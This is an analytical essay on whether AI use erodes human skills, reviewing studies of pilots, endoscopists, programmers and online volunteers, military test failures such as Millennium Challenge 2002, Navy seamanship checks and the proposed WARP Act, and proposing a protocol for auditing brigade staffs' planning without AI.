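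The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of faults, then made instruments fail. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said something was wrong. Five didn't compare it with the other altimeters, and all five drifted off their altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 pilots trusted the readings until the stall warning went off. Pilots who had practiced handling odd instrument readings at their airlines did no better, possibly because airlines rehearse only a few familiar faults.

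Casner told Inside Science that hand-eye skills are "no-brainers like tying shoes or riding a bike", whereas cognitive skills require people to stop and think. Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment in which researchers trained pilots to a set standard, stopped them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still handle the controls, but their memory for procedures and their ability to picture the aircraft's position had deteriorated.

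The 1971 experiment is better evidence of forgetting than Casner's study because it tested the pilots before the break. Nobody had tested Casner's 16 volunteers before they began using automation, so some may never have been good navigators. Hand-flying can also suffer from lack of practice. *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) had 57 Airbus pilots fly a 45-minute approach and landing, and found that their performance depended significantly on their level of practice and training.

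Casner and colleagues also asked their pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for about 30% of the variation in errors between pilots. Following the computer's work closely may help to preserve the skill, or pilots who daydream may be less careful in general. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. If the first is right, a staff officer who works through an AI's fuel estimate would keep more of the skill than one who only signs it.

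### Doctors who had AI on some days

The pilots' automation was older than modern AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four centers in Poland who use a camera to look for growths in the bowel, especially adenomas, which can become cancerous. In late 2021 the centers installed an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. It switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the doctors still did many examinations without it.

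In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

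A comment in the same journal called this the "first real-world clinical evidence" of deskilling, according to Healthcare in Europe (2025). But comparing two periods doesn't separate the effect of the AI from that of other changes. On January 1, 2022, Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening program, and the centers used the free capacity to take patients off their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have spent less time on each inspection, but the researchers had no record of inspection times.

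The patients' median age also fell, from 62 to 59. Doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and in 15% of younger ones, so a fall of six percentage points in the share of older patients would by itself lower the detection rate by a little over one point. The drop in detection remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. But they could adjust only for what the centers had recorded, and they didn't know the reason for 37% of the examinations.

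The low detection rate with AI is also puzzling. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised detection by about eight percentage points. The doctors had found adenomas in 28.4% of patients without AI a few months earlier, so a similar gain would have brought them to about 36%, but with AI they found adenomas in only 25.3%. Either the doctors had become worse even with help, or something else, such as a different mix of patients, had made adenomas rarer or harder to find.

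Lack of practice is a poor explanation for the drop, because the doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without AI, and the total number of unaided examinations fell by less than a fifth. If the AI caused the drop, it more likely did so by making the doctors look less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggest that relying on AI can leave doctors less motivated and less focused when they work without it.

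Clinics that went through the same suspension without getting AI would have made a useful control group. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomized crossover trials, in which each doctor works both with and without AI, in random order. In June 2026 one of them, Yuichi Mori, was still saying that more studies were needed to confirm the effect, according to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*

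The Polish figures also show how an audit could overrate a staff's AI. In the second period, detection was 22.4% without AI and 25.3% with it, so the AI seems to add about three points. But detection with AI was still about three points lower than in the first period. An army that first compares its staffs' work with and without AI after a year of using it could credit the tool with a gain that partly reflects the staffs' decline.

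### What ten minutes of AI help can do

Randomly choosing who gets AI avoids most of the problems with the Polish comparison. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three such experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, everyone worked through 12 fraction problems, and about half had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with the answers. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the others solved 73% and skipped 11%.

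The first experiment had a flaw that could have exaggerated the gap. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 25% of the people without AI and only 3% of those with it. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a test that everyone took before the AI appeared. They also gave the people without AI a sidebar of worked solutions, which disappeared when the other group lost the AI. The gap shrank to 71% versus 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

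In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the people who had used AI got 76% right, compared with 89% for the others, and again skipped more often. The effect therefore isn't confined to arithmetic, though its size varies a good deal.

How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, participants who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems on their own. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. But participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may have been more determined to begin with.

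These experiments didn't measure long-term decay, because people don't forget fractions in ten minutes. The AI users may have given up sooner because they were used to instant answers, or they may have needed a few problems to readjust. The participants without AI had also just had more practice solving problems alone. The final test came immediately and had only three problems, so the experiments don't show how long the drop lasts. Participants also earned the same whether or not they answered correctly, while an officer in front of a commander has stronger reasons to keep trying.

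### How to tell forgetting from a slow start or low effort

A low score without AI can have at least three causes, and each needs a different remedy. Skills may have decayed over a long period, which regular practice can prevent. People may be confused by the switch from one way of working to another, which should pass within hours or days. Or they may still have the skill but try less hard because they expect help. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which doctors detected significantly less when they expected support from AI.

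| Cause of a low score | What examiners would see | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term decay | Scores stay low over several problems and fall further after longer periods without practice | AI users and non-users, both tested without AI before and after a long period |
| Switching drop | The first problem goes badly and later ones go better | Several problems in a row without AI |
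| Lower effort when expecting help | People stop earlier and check less | The same task, with random assignment of who expects AI to review the work |

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) gives the change in skill as ΔK = K₁ − K₀, where K₀ is what a person can do without AI at the start and K₁ is what they can do without it after a period of use. The formula rightly leaves out the person's score while using AI. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants' results with AI consistently overestimated how well they did once it was removed.

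The year-long comparison that would suit the Nellis crews could also separate skill decay from a drop caused by switching back to planning without AI, if it ended with three test problems instead of one. Suppose 20 staffs average 60 out of 100 without AI, and ten of them, picked at random, then use AI for a year while the rest plan by hand. On the three final problems, the staffs that planned by hand average 58 each time, while those that used AI average 36, 46 and 48.

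On the first problem, the AI users are 24 points below their old score and the hand planners are two points below theirs, so a year of AI use has lowered the AI users' scores by 22 points. By the third problem, the drop is ten points. They regained the other 12 with a little practice, so that part of the drop came from the switch to planning without AI or from skills that were quick to refresh. Those 12 points may hardly matter to a commander who expects some warning before losing the tools, but they matter a great deal if the network could fail an hour before an order is due.

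The examiners need to check effort separately. Before a fourth problem, they tell half of the AI users that an AI will correct their plan before the commander sees it, and tell the rest that nobody will. If the first group scores 42 and the second 48, expecting help lowers the score by six points. The second group expects no help but still scores ten points below the hand planners, so skill decay is the most likely explanation for that gap. A year of instant answers could also have left people with a lasting habit of giving up early. Recording how long each staff works before it hands in a plan would help show whether this happened.

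None of the studies of pilots, doctors or online volunteers makes all of these comparisons. The best hint that office workers lose skills to automation comes from accountants who had spent more than a decade using an automated system that had no AI. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, who studied them, told Scientific American that by the time they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

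### People who never learned the skill

The Polish doctors and the airline pilots had learned their jobs before the automation arrived. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied people learning something new. They asked 52 programmers, most with at least seven years' experience, to complete two tasks with a software library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

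The programmers who used AI scored 17 percentage points lower than those who didn't, and they weren't significantly faster on the tasks. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and fixed them on their own, which was probably how they learned. Those with AI had produced working code without learning how it worked. They hadn't lost a skill, because none of them had it at the start.

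Shen and Tamkin also found it hard to keep AI out of the test. In an early trial run, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After a stricter warning, about 25% still did. The researchers moved to a different recruiting platform and checked screen recordings. Officers supervised by a commander may be more obedient, but relying on instructions alone is still risky.

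AI doesn't always prevent learning. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, people who asked it to explain concepts tended to do well on the quiz, while those who had it do the work scored below 40%, although each group had only a few members. In a 211-person trial described by Fan, access to an assistant raised participants' scores when they later worked without AI, and most of the gain lasted a week. In another trial, with about 1,000 high-school students, a chatbot that gave answers lowered their later exam scores by 17%, while a version that gave hints caused no detectable harm. A staff tool that has a junior planner enter a fuel estimate before it shows its own might therefore harm the planner's skills less than one that fills in the figure.

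These differences are hard to see while people still have the AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which followed 10,419 competitive programmers, notes that someone who practices with AI and someone who uses it to avoid practice can hand in identical work. Ordinary users who showed signs of relying on AI improved more slowly. This pattern did not appear among users connected to elite contests, who had to qualify without AI. The contests may select people who use AI well, so the result doesn't show that testing people without AI causes them to learn.

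Newcomers can also lose some contact with experienced colleagues. In interviews for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), nearly all the junior programmers said they now asked AI their basic how-to questions and went to senior colleagues with questions about project rules and design. One felt they would "never be as good at programming as someone who grew up without artificial intelligence", though this was an impression and not a test result. Similarly, a captain who asks AI instead of a major how long a bridge crossing takes may not hear about one that took twice as long.

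Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied these concerns to the armed forces in a *Foreign Affairs* essay in August 2026. According to CSET's *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military* (2026), the essay examines how the Pentagon's growing use of AI in operations and training could affect military decisions and human judgment. It reportedly cites research on computer scientists and oncologists. This most likely refers to Shen and Tamkin's study of programmers and the Polish study of doctors, although those doctors were endoscopists. Neither study tested military planning. If these are the studies cited, the evidence that newcomers learn less is stronger than the evidence that experienced people get worse, because only the programming study randomly assigned people to use AI.

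The number of people who have never worked without AI will grow. A former Pentagon official predicts in Just Security's *AI's Hidden National Security Cost* that future national security staff will have used generative AI from kindergarten through their first job. Casner and colleagues warn that their fairly reassuring result for hand-flying assumes that pilots mastered the skill before they began relying on automation, and might not hold if airlines changed their pilot training.

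### What carries over to a planning staff

Planning is more like the pilots' navigation than their hand-flying. A staff has to remember what comes next, keep track of what has changed and notice when two figures are inconsistent. Similar skills faded in the 1971 experiment, and Casner's pilots struggled with them, so officers may not retain planning the way they retain riding a bike. Staffs also practice less than the people in these studies. The Polish doctors did hundreds of examinations without AI in three months, while a brigade may write only a few full orders in a year.

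The size of the losses carries over less well to military staffs, because they plan as a group. The copilot in Casner's simulator had instructions not to point out errors or suggest solutions. In a staff, a supply officer might notice that the operations section has routed trucks over a weak bridge, so the group could do better than expected from its members' individual scores. It could also do worse if everyone assumes that somebody else has checked.

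Staff turnover can also look like forgetting, because it can lower a staff's score even when no planner has lost any skill. Suppose every planner on a staff scores 60 without AI, and a third of the staff leave each year. Their replacements have only ever planned with AI and score 30. After three years, about 30% of the original planners remain (⅔ × ⅔ × ⅔). If the staff's score is the average of its members' scores, it has fallen from 60 to about 39.

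An examiner who saw only the two averages might order a refresher course, which would do little for newcomers who never learned to plan without AI. They need to learn planning from the beginning, from someone who can still teach it. Any program of repeated measurements, such as the one in the WARP Act, should therefore track individuals as well as units, and record who has ever planned without AI. Where those records are missing, a few days of practice may help show who once had the skill, because those people will usually improve faster than people learning it for the first time.

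Military schools could collect the missing information before officers reach a headquarters. The Defence Horizon Journal's *Emerging Technologies And The Enduring Principles Of War In European Officer Education* proposes that cadets learn the basics without technology, then add digital tools, then work under stress with the tools taken away, and be graded on that last stage. The proposal covers platoon skills such as navigation and reporting, but a staff college could teach planning in the same order. If the college also graded the first stage, each officer would have a personal K₀, and a later audit could show whether that officer had lost the skill or never had much of it.

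## Military tests that became rituals, and one that did not

Comparing staffs before and after they adopt AI only works if their scores are accurate. The US military has produced misleading test results, often without anyone intending to deceive. It has also run at least one test that was good enough to produce unwelcome results.

### The fleet that came back

Millennium Challenge 2002 was a three-week war game that mixed live troops with computer simulations and cost $250 million, according to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024). US Joint Forces Command ran it with more than 13,500 service members. The aim was to assess "rapid decisive operations", a concept for winning wars quickly with better information, according to U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*.

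The American side was called Blue and the enemy Red. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, played a rogue Red commander whose troops held disputed islands in the Gulf. The Pentagon declassified his account, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (Van Riper, 2002), in 2024.

Blue sent Red a list of demands with a deadline of July 27. Van Riper tried twice to open talks and failed. On July 26 he rehearsed an air attack with about two-thirds of the aircraft he meant to use, and Blue didn't react. When more American amphibious ships came through the strait early the next morning, he decided to strike first, using aircraft, boats and missiles together. He knew Blue could intercept his communications, so couriers carried his most sensitive messages and control towers signaled to pilots with lights. The National Security Archive reports that the attack,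 launched partly from commercial ships, defeated the fleet in ten minutes.

A retired Navy officer with 30 years' experience judged that Blue's losses included major warships and four amphibious ships. The group controlling the exercise ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. According to Van Riper, the group had worked backward from the smallest number of ships Blue needed to continue.

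Red also faced more and more restrictions. From the start, it could not begin a significant attack between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m., because Blue had too few people to run the simulation around the clock. The organizers then changed the night rules twice in two days, and the final version let Blue, but not Red, start a ground battle at night. The exercise director barred Van Riper from using chemical weapons. From July 29, the director also sent orders to Red's units without going through Van Riper. Red had to switch on air-defense radars so that Blue could bomb them, and the controllers planned to switch off any that survived.

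By August the controllers were deciding outcomes directly. Blue could not gather enough force to attack four islands, so the controllers had Red's troops surrender on two of them. When Blue's sensors failed to find the character Van Riper played, the controllers gave Blue the character's location every day until his planned death on August 9.

### The organizers' defense

Gen. William Kernan, who headed Joint Forces Command, answered the criticism at a press briefing that September (*Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, 2002). He said Van Riper had judged an experiment as if it were an exercise. Congress had required live forces as well as simulation, and the large transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours. In a real war, Blue would have waited for a chemical attack to clear or landed somewhere else, but waiting during the experiment would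 have meant losing the aircraft.

Kernan also argued that the sinking of the fleet resulted partly from the software. The live ships had to stay in peacetime training lanes close to shore, and the simulation copied their positions. In a war, the ships would have stayed over the horizon. The simulated ships' defenses had kept firing at civilian traffic, so the organizers had switched some of the defenses off.

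This is a serious objection to treating Red's victory as a forecast, though one check gave it little support. The retired officer found that the software had prevented Blue from shooting down missiles launched by aircraft. Even with all the hits from those missiles removed, Blue would have lost only one ship fewer. But his correction still left the fleet near the shore, so it did not address Kernan's main point.

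Kernan denied that the organizers had decided the result in advance. Some evidence supports him, since his command judged only two of its four main concepts ready to go forward. But the command's final report calls the event "the most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date". Van Riper thought the event could be presented only as a training exercise.

Refloating the fleet was reasonable, since the organizers could not send thousands of people home on the fourth day just because a simulation had sunk their ships. But the rest of the exercise was poor evidence that the concept could beat an enemy who fights back. Kernan said of one forced raid that the organizers cared less about whether the commander won than about how he planned it. Scripting the raid for that purpose was fair. Examiners have to invent a problem for a staff to solve, but they should not decide in advance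 that the staff will succeed.

A planning audit would face the same pressure. If a staff without AI fails to issue its order by 6 p.m., 3,000 soldiers may be waiting in the field with nothing to do. The examiners can hand out an order they wrote beforehand so that the soldiers get their training, but the staff's score should still show that it issued no order by 6 p.m.

### How officers came to certify work they had not done

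Millennium Challenge was a single event with an unusually determined critic, Van Riper, but routine reporting has no such critic. *Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015), a study for the Army War College, examined routine reporting through discussions with officers about the reports they signed.

The officers could not do everything the Army required of them. Wong and Gerras cite a 2002 count in which company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days. Even a commander who used every available day would have left 41 days of training undone, or about 14%. Headquarters still wanted confirmation that units had completed all the training.

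Officers coped by treating some reports as a formality. In one squad, a soldier took the same online course nine times so that every member would have a certificate. Officers called such reporting "checking the box" or giving headquarters what it wanted, which made it easier not to think of it as lying. Other examples in the study include adjusting a trusted sergeant's weight on an evaluation and writing off a container of surplus sunglasses. Wong and Gerras found similar habits in combat zones and argue that much of the dishonesty is "encouraged and sanctioned by the military institution".

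The discussions are good evidence of how false reports come about, because officers had little reason to invent stories that made them look bad. But the discussions can't show what share of the Army's reports are false.

Army Secretary Mark Esper dropped some mandatory training in 2018, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to it across the armed forces in 2025. Fewer requirements should ease the pressure to falsify reports, but to know whether reports became more accurate, someone would have to compare a sample of certificates with what the units can actually do.

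An order requiring every brigade to certify each year that it can plan without AI would add to a calendar that already requires 41 more days than brigades have. If practice and testing take five days, many brigades will report having done them when they have not. An army that wants the audit therefore has to drop another requirement or test fewer brigades. Outside examiners would also make false reports harder, because they would watch the staff planning instead of asking the commander whether it can plan without AI.

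### The Navy's checks of junior officers

The Navy did something like this in 2018, the year after the destroyers Fitzgerald and John S. McCain collided with merchant ships, killing 17 sailors. From January to March, the school that trains surface officers tested 164 junior officers in bridge simulators. All were on their first tour at sea and had qualified as officer of the deck, the person who directs the ship's movements on the captain's behalf.

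*Measurement and Analysis of Officer of the Deck Competency* (Cunha and Dearth, 2019) reports that the school chose the officers at random from 61 ships. Participation was mandatory, and everyone selected took part. Vice Adm. Richard Brown, who commanded the surface force, told The Washington Times (2018) that some captains tried to send their "most seasoned" officers instead but were not allowed to.

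The visits were announced in advance. In late February, *Surface Warfare* (2018), a notice on Naval Surface Force Pacific's website, listed the ports where the school had already held checks and others where it planned to, including Pearl Harbor. An officer there could have studied the navigation rules, but would have had more trouble finding out about the simulated voyage, because everyone tested had to sign an agreement not to discuss it.

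Each officer took a written exam and then guided a simulated ship past a series of hazards. A senior officer who had already commanded a ship played the captain and graded the performance. Other staff played junior members of the bridge team, wearing civilian clothes so their higher rank wouldn't unsettle the officer being tested. At each decision point, the assessor gave zero, one, three or five points for tasks such as applying the navigation rules and talking to other ships.

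| Overall result | Officers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No concerns | 27 | 16% |
| Some concerns | 108 | 66% |
| Significant concerns | 29 | 18% |

Navy Times' *Troubling US Navy review finds widespread shortfalls in basic seamanship* (2018) reports that most of the officers knew the navigation rules but struggled to apply them, especially in poor visibility, and that they also had trouble with radar. Most kept clear of other ships, but those who came close to a collision often didn't know how to avoid one. A written exam alone would have missed many of these weaknesses.

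Captains had certified in writing that all 164 officers could do the job. According to *Navy Readiness* (2019), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, school officials said that the 29 in the bottom group probably shouldn't have qualified. The captains weren't necessarily lying, since the Navy had given them no common standard. Some officers told GAO that they had qualified without ever standing a watch at sea.

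Because the school chose the officers at random, the Navy could generalize from them. If 18% of a random sample of 164 have serious weaknesses, the share among all such officers is probably between 12% and 24%. This calculation would not have been possible if the captains had chosen the officers. The result still applies only to the newest qualified officers. Brown said he had expected roughly this spread.

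The grading was weaker than the selection. One senior assessor covered three home ports, while the other three covered one area each. If San Diego's officers did badly, the Navy couldn't tell whether they were less skilled or had a stricter grader. Cunha and Dearth also found that some assessors apparently added up the points while others estimated an overall score.

### What followed from the checks

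The Navy acted on the results quickly. It raised radar training in its basic course from two hours to 11 and told ships to practice escaping from near-collisions in the simulators. It also used the test to judge a new course, and some students with no experience at sea did better than qualified officers who had been at sea for more than a year.

It was harder to tell whether the fleet improved. NOSI's *Navy Says JO Ship-Driving Skills Show Modest Improvement as GAO Raises Questions* (2019) reports the Navy's claim of modest progress since the collisions. GAO reported that same month that 38 officers tested in 2019 had done no better than those tested in 2018. But the 2019 group had taken their basic course before the Navy changed it, and the sample was small. If 18% of the 38 had serious weaknesses, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points either way, so the test could easily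 have missed a modest improvement.

The Navy completed a second fleet-wide round in April 2020. It then replaced the random checks with ten tests at fixed points in an officer's career, and had all ten in place by March 2022, according to GAO's *Navy Readiness* web page. Scheduled tests cover everyone, and the Navy has compared their results with the logbooks of more than 1,400 officers. But an officer who knows the date can prepare. GAO had also warned that a test at the end of a course may measure less accurately how well an officer drove a ship before the course. The original checks did not become a ritual, partly because they were new and nobody had learned how to prepare for them.

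### How a staff could spoil a planning audit

The three cases suggest six ways a planning audit could go wrong, each with a remedy that has its own drawbacks.

| What spoils the result | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The staff knows the date | Give short notice | Disrupts other training and leave |
| The staff knows the scenario | Set a problem it hasn't seen | Someone must write new problems of similar difficulty |
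| The commander picks the team | Choose at random | Some staffs will be new or short of people |
| The staff prepares products in advance | Collect stored work and change the ground and the enemy | The staff loses notes it would have in a war |
| Graders come from the same command | Bring in outsiders | Takes experienced officers away from other jobs |
| Careers depend on passing | Keep results apart from promotion | Gives people less reason to try hard |

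An unannounced audit is rarely practical, because brigades book large exercises far in advance and an examiner who arrives without notice may find half the staff on leave. A workable compromise is to announce a two-week field exercise but not the day on which the AI will be switched off. The staff can still practice beforehand, but it can't use the AI to finish that day's products early.

A scenario gets harder to keep secret each time it is used. The Navy gave each officer the same starting conditions, which made scores comparable, but an officer who had taken the test could have told others what to expect. An army could give several staffs the same problem on the same day, but it would then need several teams of graders at once. Giving each staff a different problem requires fewer graders, but a low score may then mean only that the staff got a harder problem.

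A commander who chooses which planners take the test can distort the result without anyone cheating. If a headquarters had 12 planners whose individual scores ran from 40 to 95 in steps of five, their average would be 67.5. The best four would average 87.5, so sending only them would make the headquarters look 20 points better.

Choosing four of the 12 at random would remove that bias, but it might put together people who have never planned together. A better method is to choose whole headquarters at random and test whoever is on duty. An army with 30 brigades could test six a year, which would cost much less than testing all 30. If every brigade stays in the draw, about a third (0.8⁵) will go five years without a test. Removing brigades once they have been tested would spread the tests more evenly, but those brigades would know they would not be tested again for a while and could stop practicing.

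Confiscating prepared products can make a test too hard, because a real staff would go into battle with fuel tables and notes on the enemy that its own people had compiled. It is hard to trace which old files contain AI output, so examiners can give every staff the same basic set, written by people, and accept that the score will be a little less realistic.

Outside graders matter most when the organization running the test wants a particular answer. Joint Forces Command had developed the concept it was testing and also decided how many ships had sunk. For a planning audit, the graders should come from outside both the brigade's division and the office that bought the AI. They also need to rotate between sites so that one strict grader doesn't lower a whole region's results. Outsiders may misjudge a plan because they don't know the unit's equipment, so they should be able to ask factual questions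 of someone who does.

Keeping test results out of promotion decisions is probably the hardest remedy to apply. The Navy said its checks were not meant to punish anyone, but the assessors emailed each officer's result to his or her captain. That helped captains fix weaknesses, but it also showed the result to the person with the most influence over the officer's career. A planning audit has the same conflict. A general needs to know if a brigade due to deploy next month can't write an order by hand, but may find it hard to forget this when comparing colonels for promotion.

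One compromise is to give the general a list of weaknesses and the date of a second test, and send the numerical score only to the people who compile results for the whole army. If the stakes are too low, a staff may stop work early, which a record of its working hours would show.

### When rehearsal builds the skill

Concern about units preparing for a test can go too far. If a brigade hears that an audit is coming and spends a month writing orders by hand, it may well get better at it, which is what the army wanted. An announced test could do more good than a surprise one that accurately records how poor everyone's skills are. The crew of the Essex trained for months before crossing the Pacific by the stars, and their skill was still real.

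Whether this defense holds depends mainly on what the staff rehearses. In a made-up example, two brigades both score 45 out of 100 without AI. The first spends May planning a river crossing, a retreat, a city defense and a relief convoy. The second spends May on the valley defense it expects to face in June. On the valley defense, the first brigade scores 62 and the second scores 85. In September, examiners give both an unfamiliar mountain attack without warning, and the first scores 58 and the second 47.

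The first brigade gained 13 points that carried over to a new problem and lasted three months. The second gained two such points but scored much higher in June, so an examiner who saw only the June scores would rank the brigades in the wrong order.

The people who practice also have to be the ones who fight. If a contractor writes the templates or a few experts do all the planning in May, the rest of the staff learns little. The staff also has to practice without AI, because if it memorizes a model's solutions to 20 likely scenarios, it has practiced only recalling them.

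The Navy's new course shows how hard this can be to judge. Its students may have beaten more experienced officers because the course taught them to handle a ship, or partly because the test took place in a simulator and they had spent more time in simulators. Testing both groups on a real bridge would help answer the question, but it would cost far more and put a ship at risk.

How much preparation is fair also depends on how much warning the staff would get in a war. A brigade that expects three weeks' notice before deploying, and would spend that time practicing, can reasonably take the test after three weeks of practice. A headquarters that might lose its AI without warning should take the test in an ordinary week.

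An army can get some of the benefits of both by announcing that every staff must be able to plan without AI, publishing the standard and keeping the problems secret. Staffs would then know what to practice but not which answers to prepare. Examiners should also record how many hours each staff practiced in the month before the test, because a brigade that scores 60 with no practice is probably more ready to plan without AI at short notice than one that scores 60 after 80 hours.

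## The WARP Act's plan for measuring skill loss

To find out whether AI is making planners less skilled, an army has to test them before they start using it and again afterwards. The U.S. Senate's *Warfighter Artificial Intelligence Readiness and Preparedness Act of 2026* (2026), or WARP Act, would order the Pentagon to do this. Senators Mark Kelly, a Democrat, and Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the bill on June 4 as S. 4683. In *Kelly Introduces Bills to Smartly Integrate AI into U.S. Military*, from Kelly's office, Cotton argues that the American advantage in future wars will depend both on using AI as much as possible and on "whether we can adapt and execute when AI systems fail".

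### What the bill would require

The Secretary of Defense would have to start the assessment by August 1, 2027, and put a senior official in charge of it. The research must include four measurements:

1. How well people perform their tasks before they use AI (the baseline).
2. How their performance changes during routine work with AI.
3. How well they keep their skills when the AI is removed or unavailable.
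4. How long they take to get back to the baseline after a long period of working with AI.

The researchers would also have to look for whatever helps people keep their skills. Under another clause, they would compare regular AI users with people who do equivalent tasks without AI. The Polish colonoscopy study had no such comparison group, which is why its result is hard to interpret.

The WARP Act defines degraded-mode operations as military operations during which AI systems, or the infrastructure that supports them, are "unavailable, partially functional, compromised, or under adversarial attack". This is much broader than human-only planning, since it covers staffs with no AI, staffs whose model answers only every third request, and staffs whose model works perfectly while hackers attack the network. A single score averaged across these conditions would mean little. The third measurement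 is narrower and comes closer to an audit of human-only planning.

The bill doesn't mention planning staffs. The official in charge would decide which jobs matter most, based on how easily their skills fade and how much time and money it takes to restore them. Planning could rank low if its skills can be restored quickly. The bill sets no sample size and provides no money, although the first report must identify any extra resources the research needs. The reports go to the congressional defense committees, and the bill doesn't require the Pentagon to publish them.

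The deadlines are also tight. The first report, which must include preliminary findings from experiments, is due within a year of the bill becoming law. A second report, on studies that follow people over time, is due within three years. If the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026 and the Pentagon started on the last permitted day, it would have five months before the first report was due and 29 months before the second. Five months is enough to collect baselines and compare work with and without AI, but too short to show what a year of AI use does to a staff, so any claim about skill decay in the first report would deserve suspicion.

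### Where the bill stands

The Senate referred the WARP Act to its Armed Services Committee. Eleven days later, the committee reported its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets US defense policy, as *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). Section 1649 of that bill has the same heading as the WARP Act's main section, "Assessment of artificial intelligence effects on warfighter skill retention and operational readiness."

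The defense bill's section has the same heading as the WARP Act's but may not have the same contents. Senator Mark Kelly's office says the bill "codifies key provisions" of the WARP Act. The office gives one example, the assessment of how adopting AI affects essential skills, and doesn't mention the four measurements. Those measurements are the part to look for in any final law, because without them the Pentagon could satisfy Congress by surveying officers about whether they feel less skilled.

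The defense bill is still unfinished. In July, Williams (2026) reported in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* that the House had passed its version by 216 votes to 212. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing that version with the Senate committee's in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page lists documents for the House bill but no compromise text. A stopgap funding bill of December 8, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), has no division for defense authorization.

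The skill assessment therefore appears to be only a proposal as of December 8, 2026. The two chambers have to agree on one text, and their negotiators can drop a section that only one chamber wants. Bills lapse if Congress hasn't passed them by the time its term ends in early January, and Kelly and Cotton would then have to start again.

### The four measurements for a brigade staff

An army doesn't need a law to run the assessment. The following protocol applies the four measurements to brigade staffs. In each session, a staff gets a new problem and has six hours to submit three courses of action and recommend one. The staff doesn't go on to write a complete order, which took the brigade at Fort Polk about 23 hours, so the sessions are short enough to run several in a week.

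| Measurement | What the staff does | When |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Two problems without AI | Before its AI tools arrive |
| Work with AI | Two problems with its usual tools | A year later |
| AI removed | Two problems without AI, mixed in random order with the two above | The same week |
| Recovery | One problem a week without AI, with practice in between | The following weeks |

A second group of staffs, chosen at random, waits a year for the AI tools and takes the same unaided tests, as in the year-long comparison suggested for the Nellis crews.

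Suppose a staff scores 58 out of 100 without AI at the start. A year later it scores 80 with AI and 44 without. The 36-point gap shows how much the staff depends on the tools. Its unaided score has fallen by 14 points, and some of that loss may have nothing to do with AI. An army that skipped the baseline would know only the 36-point gap, which would have been 22 points even if the staff had lost nothing.

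The problems have to be equally hard but different enough that an old answer is useless. Examiners could change the terrain, the enemy and the numbers but keep the same structure, such as four battalions, one bottleneck, one fuel shortage and one deadline. Two problems with the same structure may still differ in difficulty, so half the staffs should get problem A at the start and problem B a year later, and the other half the reverse. If B is harder, it then lowers the average score equally at both times. This design requires keeping both problems secret for a year, in addition to the other precautions against rehearsal.

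Random order matters because staffs get tired over a week of tests and learn what the examiners want. It also lets examiners see whether staffs that start with AI do worse on their first unaided problem than staffs that start without it.

It is hard to hide from the judges which plans were made with AI. Language models have recognizable habits of phrasing, and a staff with AI might hand in ten options instead of three. To remove some of these clues, every staff can be required to submit three options, and a clerk can retype them into the same template and redraw the sketches. Judges should also grade the first and second years' plans together in one sitting, because their standards may drift over a year. To check whether the blinding worked, the judges can then guess which plans came from a staff using AI. With 40 plans, half of them aided, a judge guessing at random would get about 20 right.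 If a judge gets 30 right, the blinding has failed and that judge's grades should be treated with some caution.

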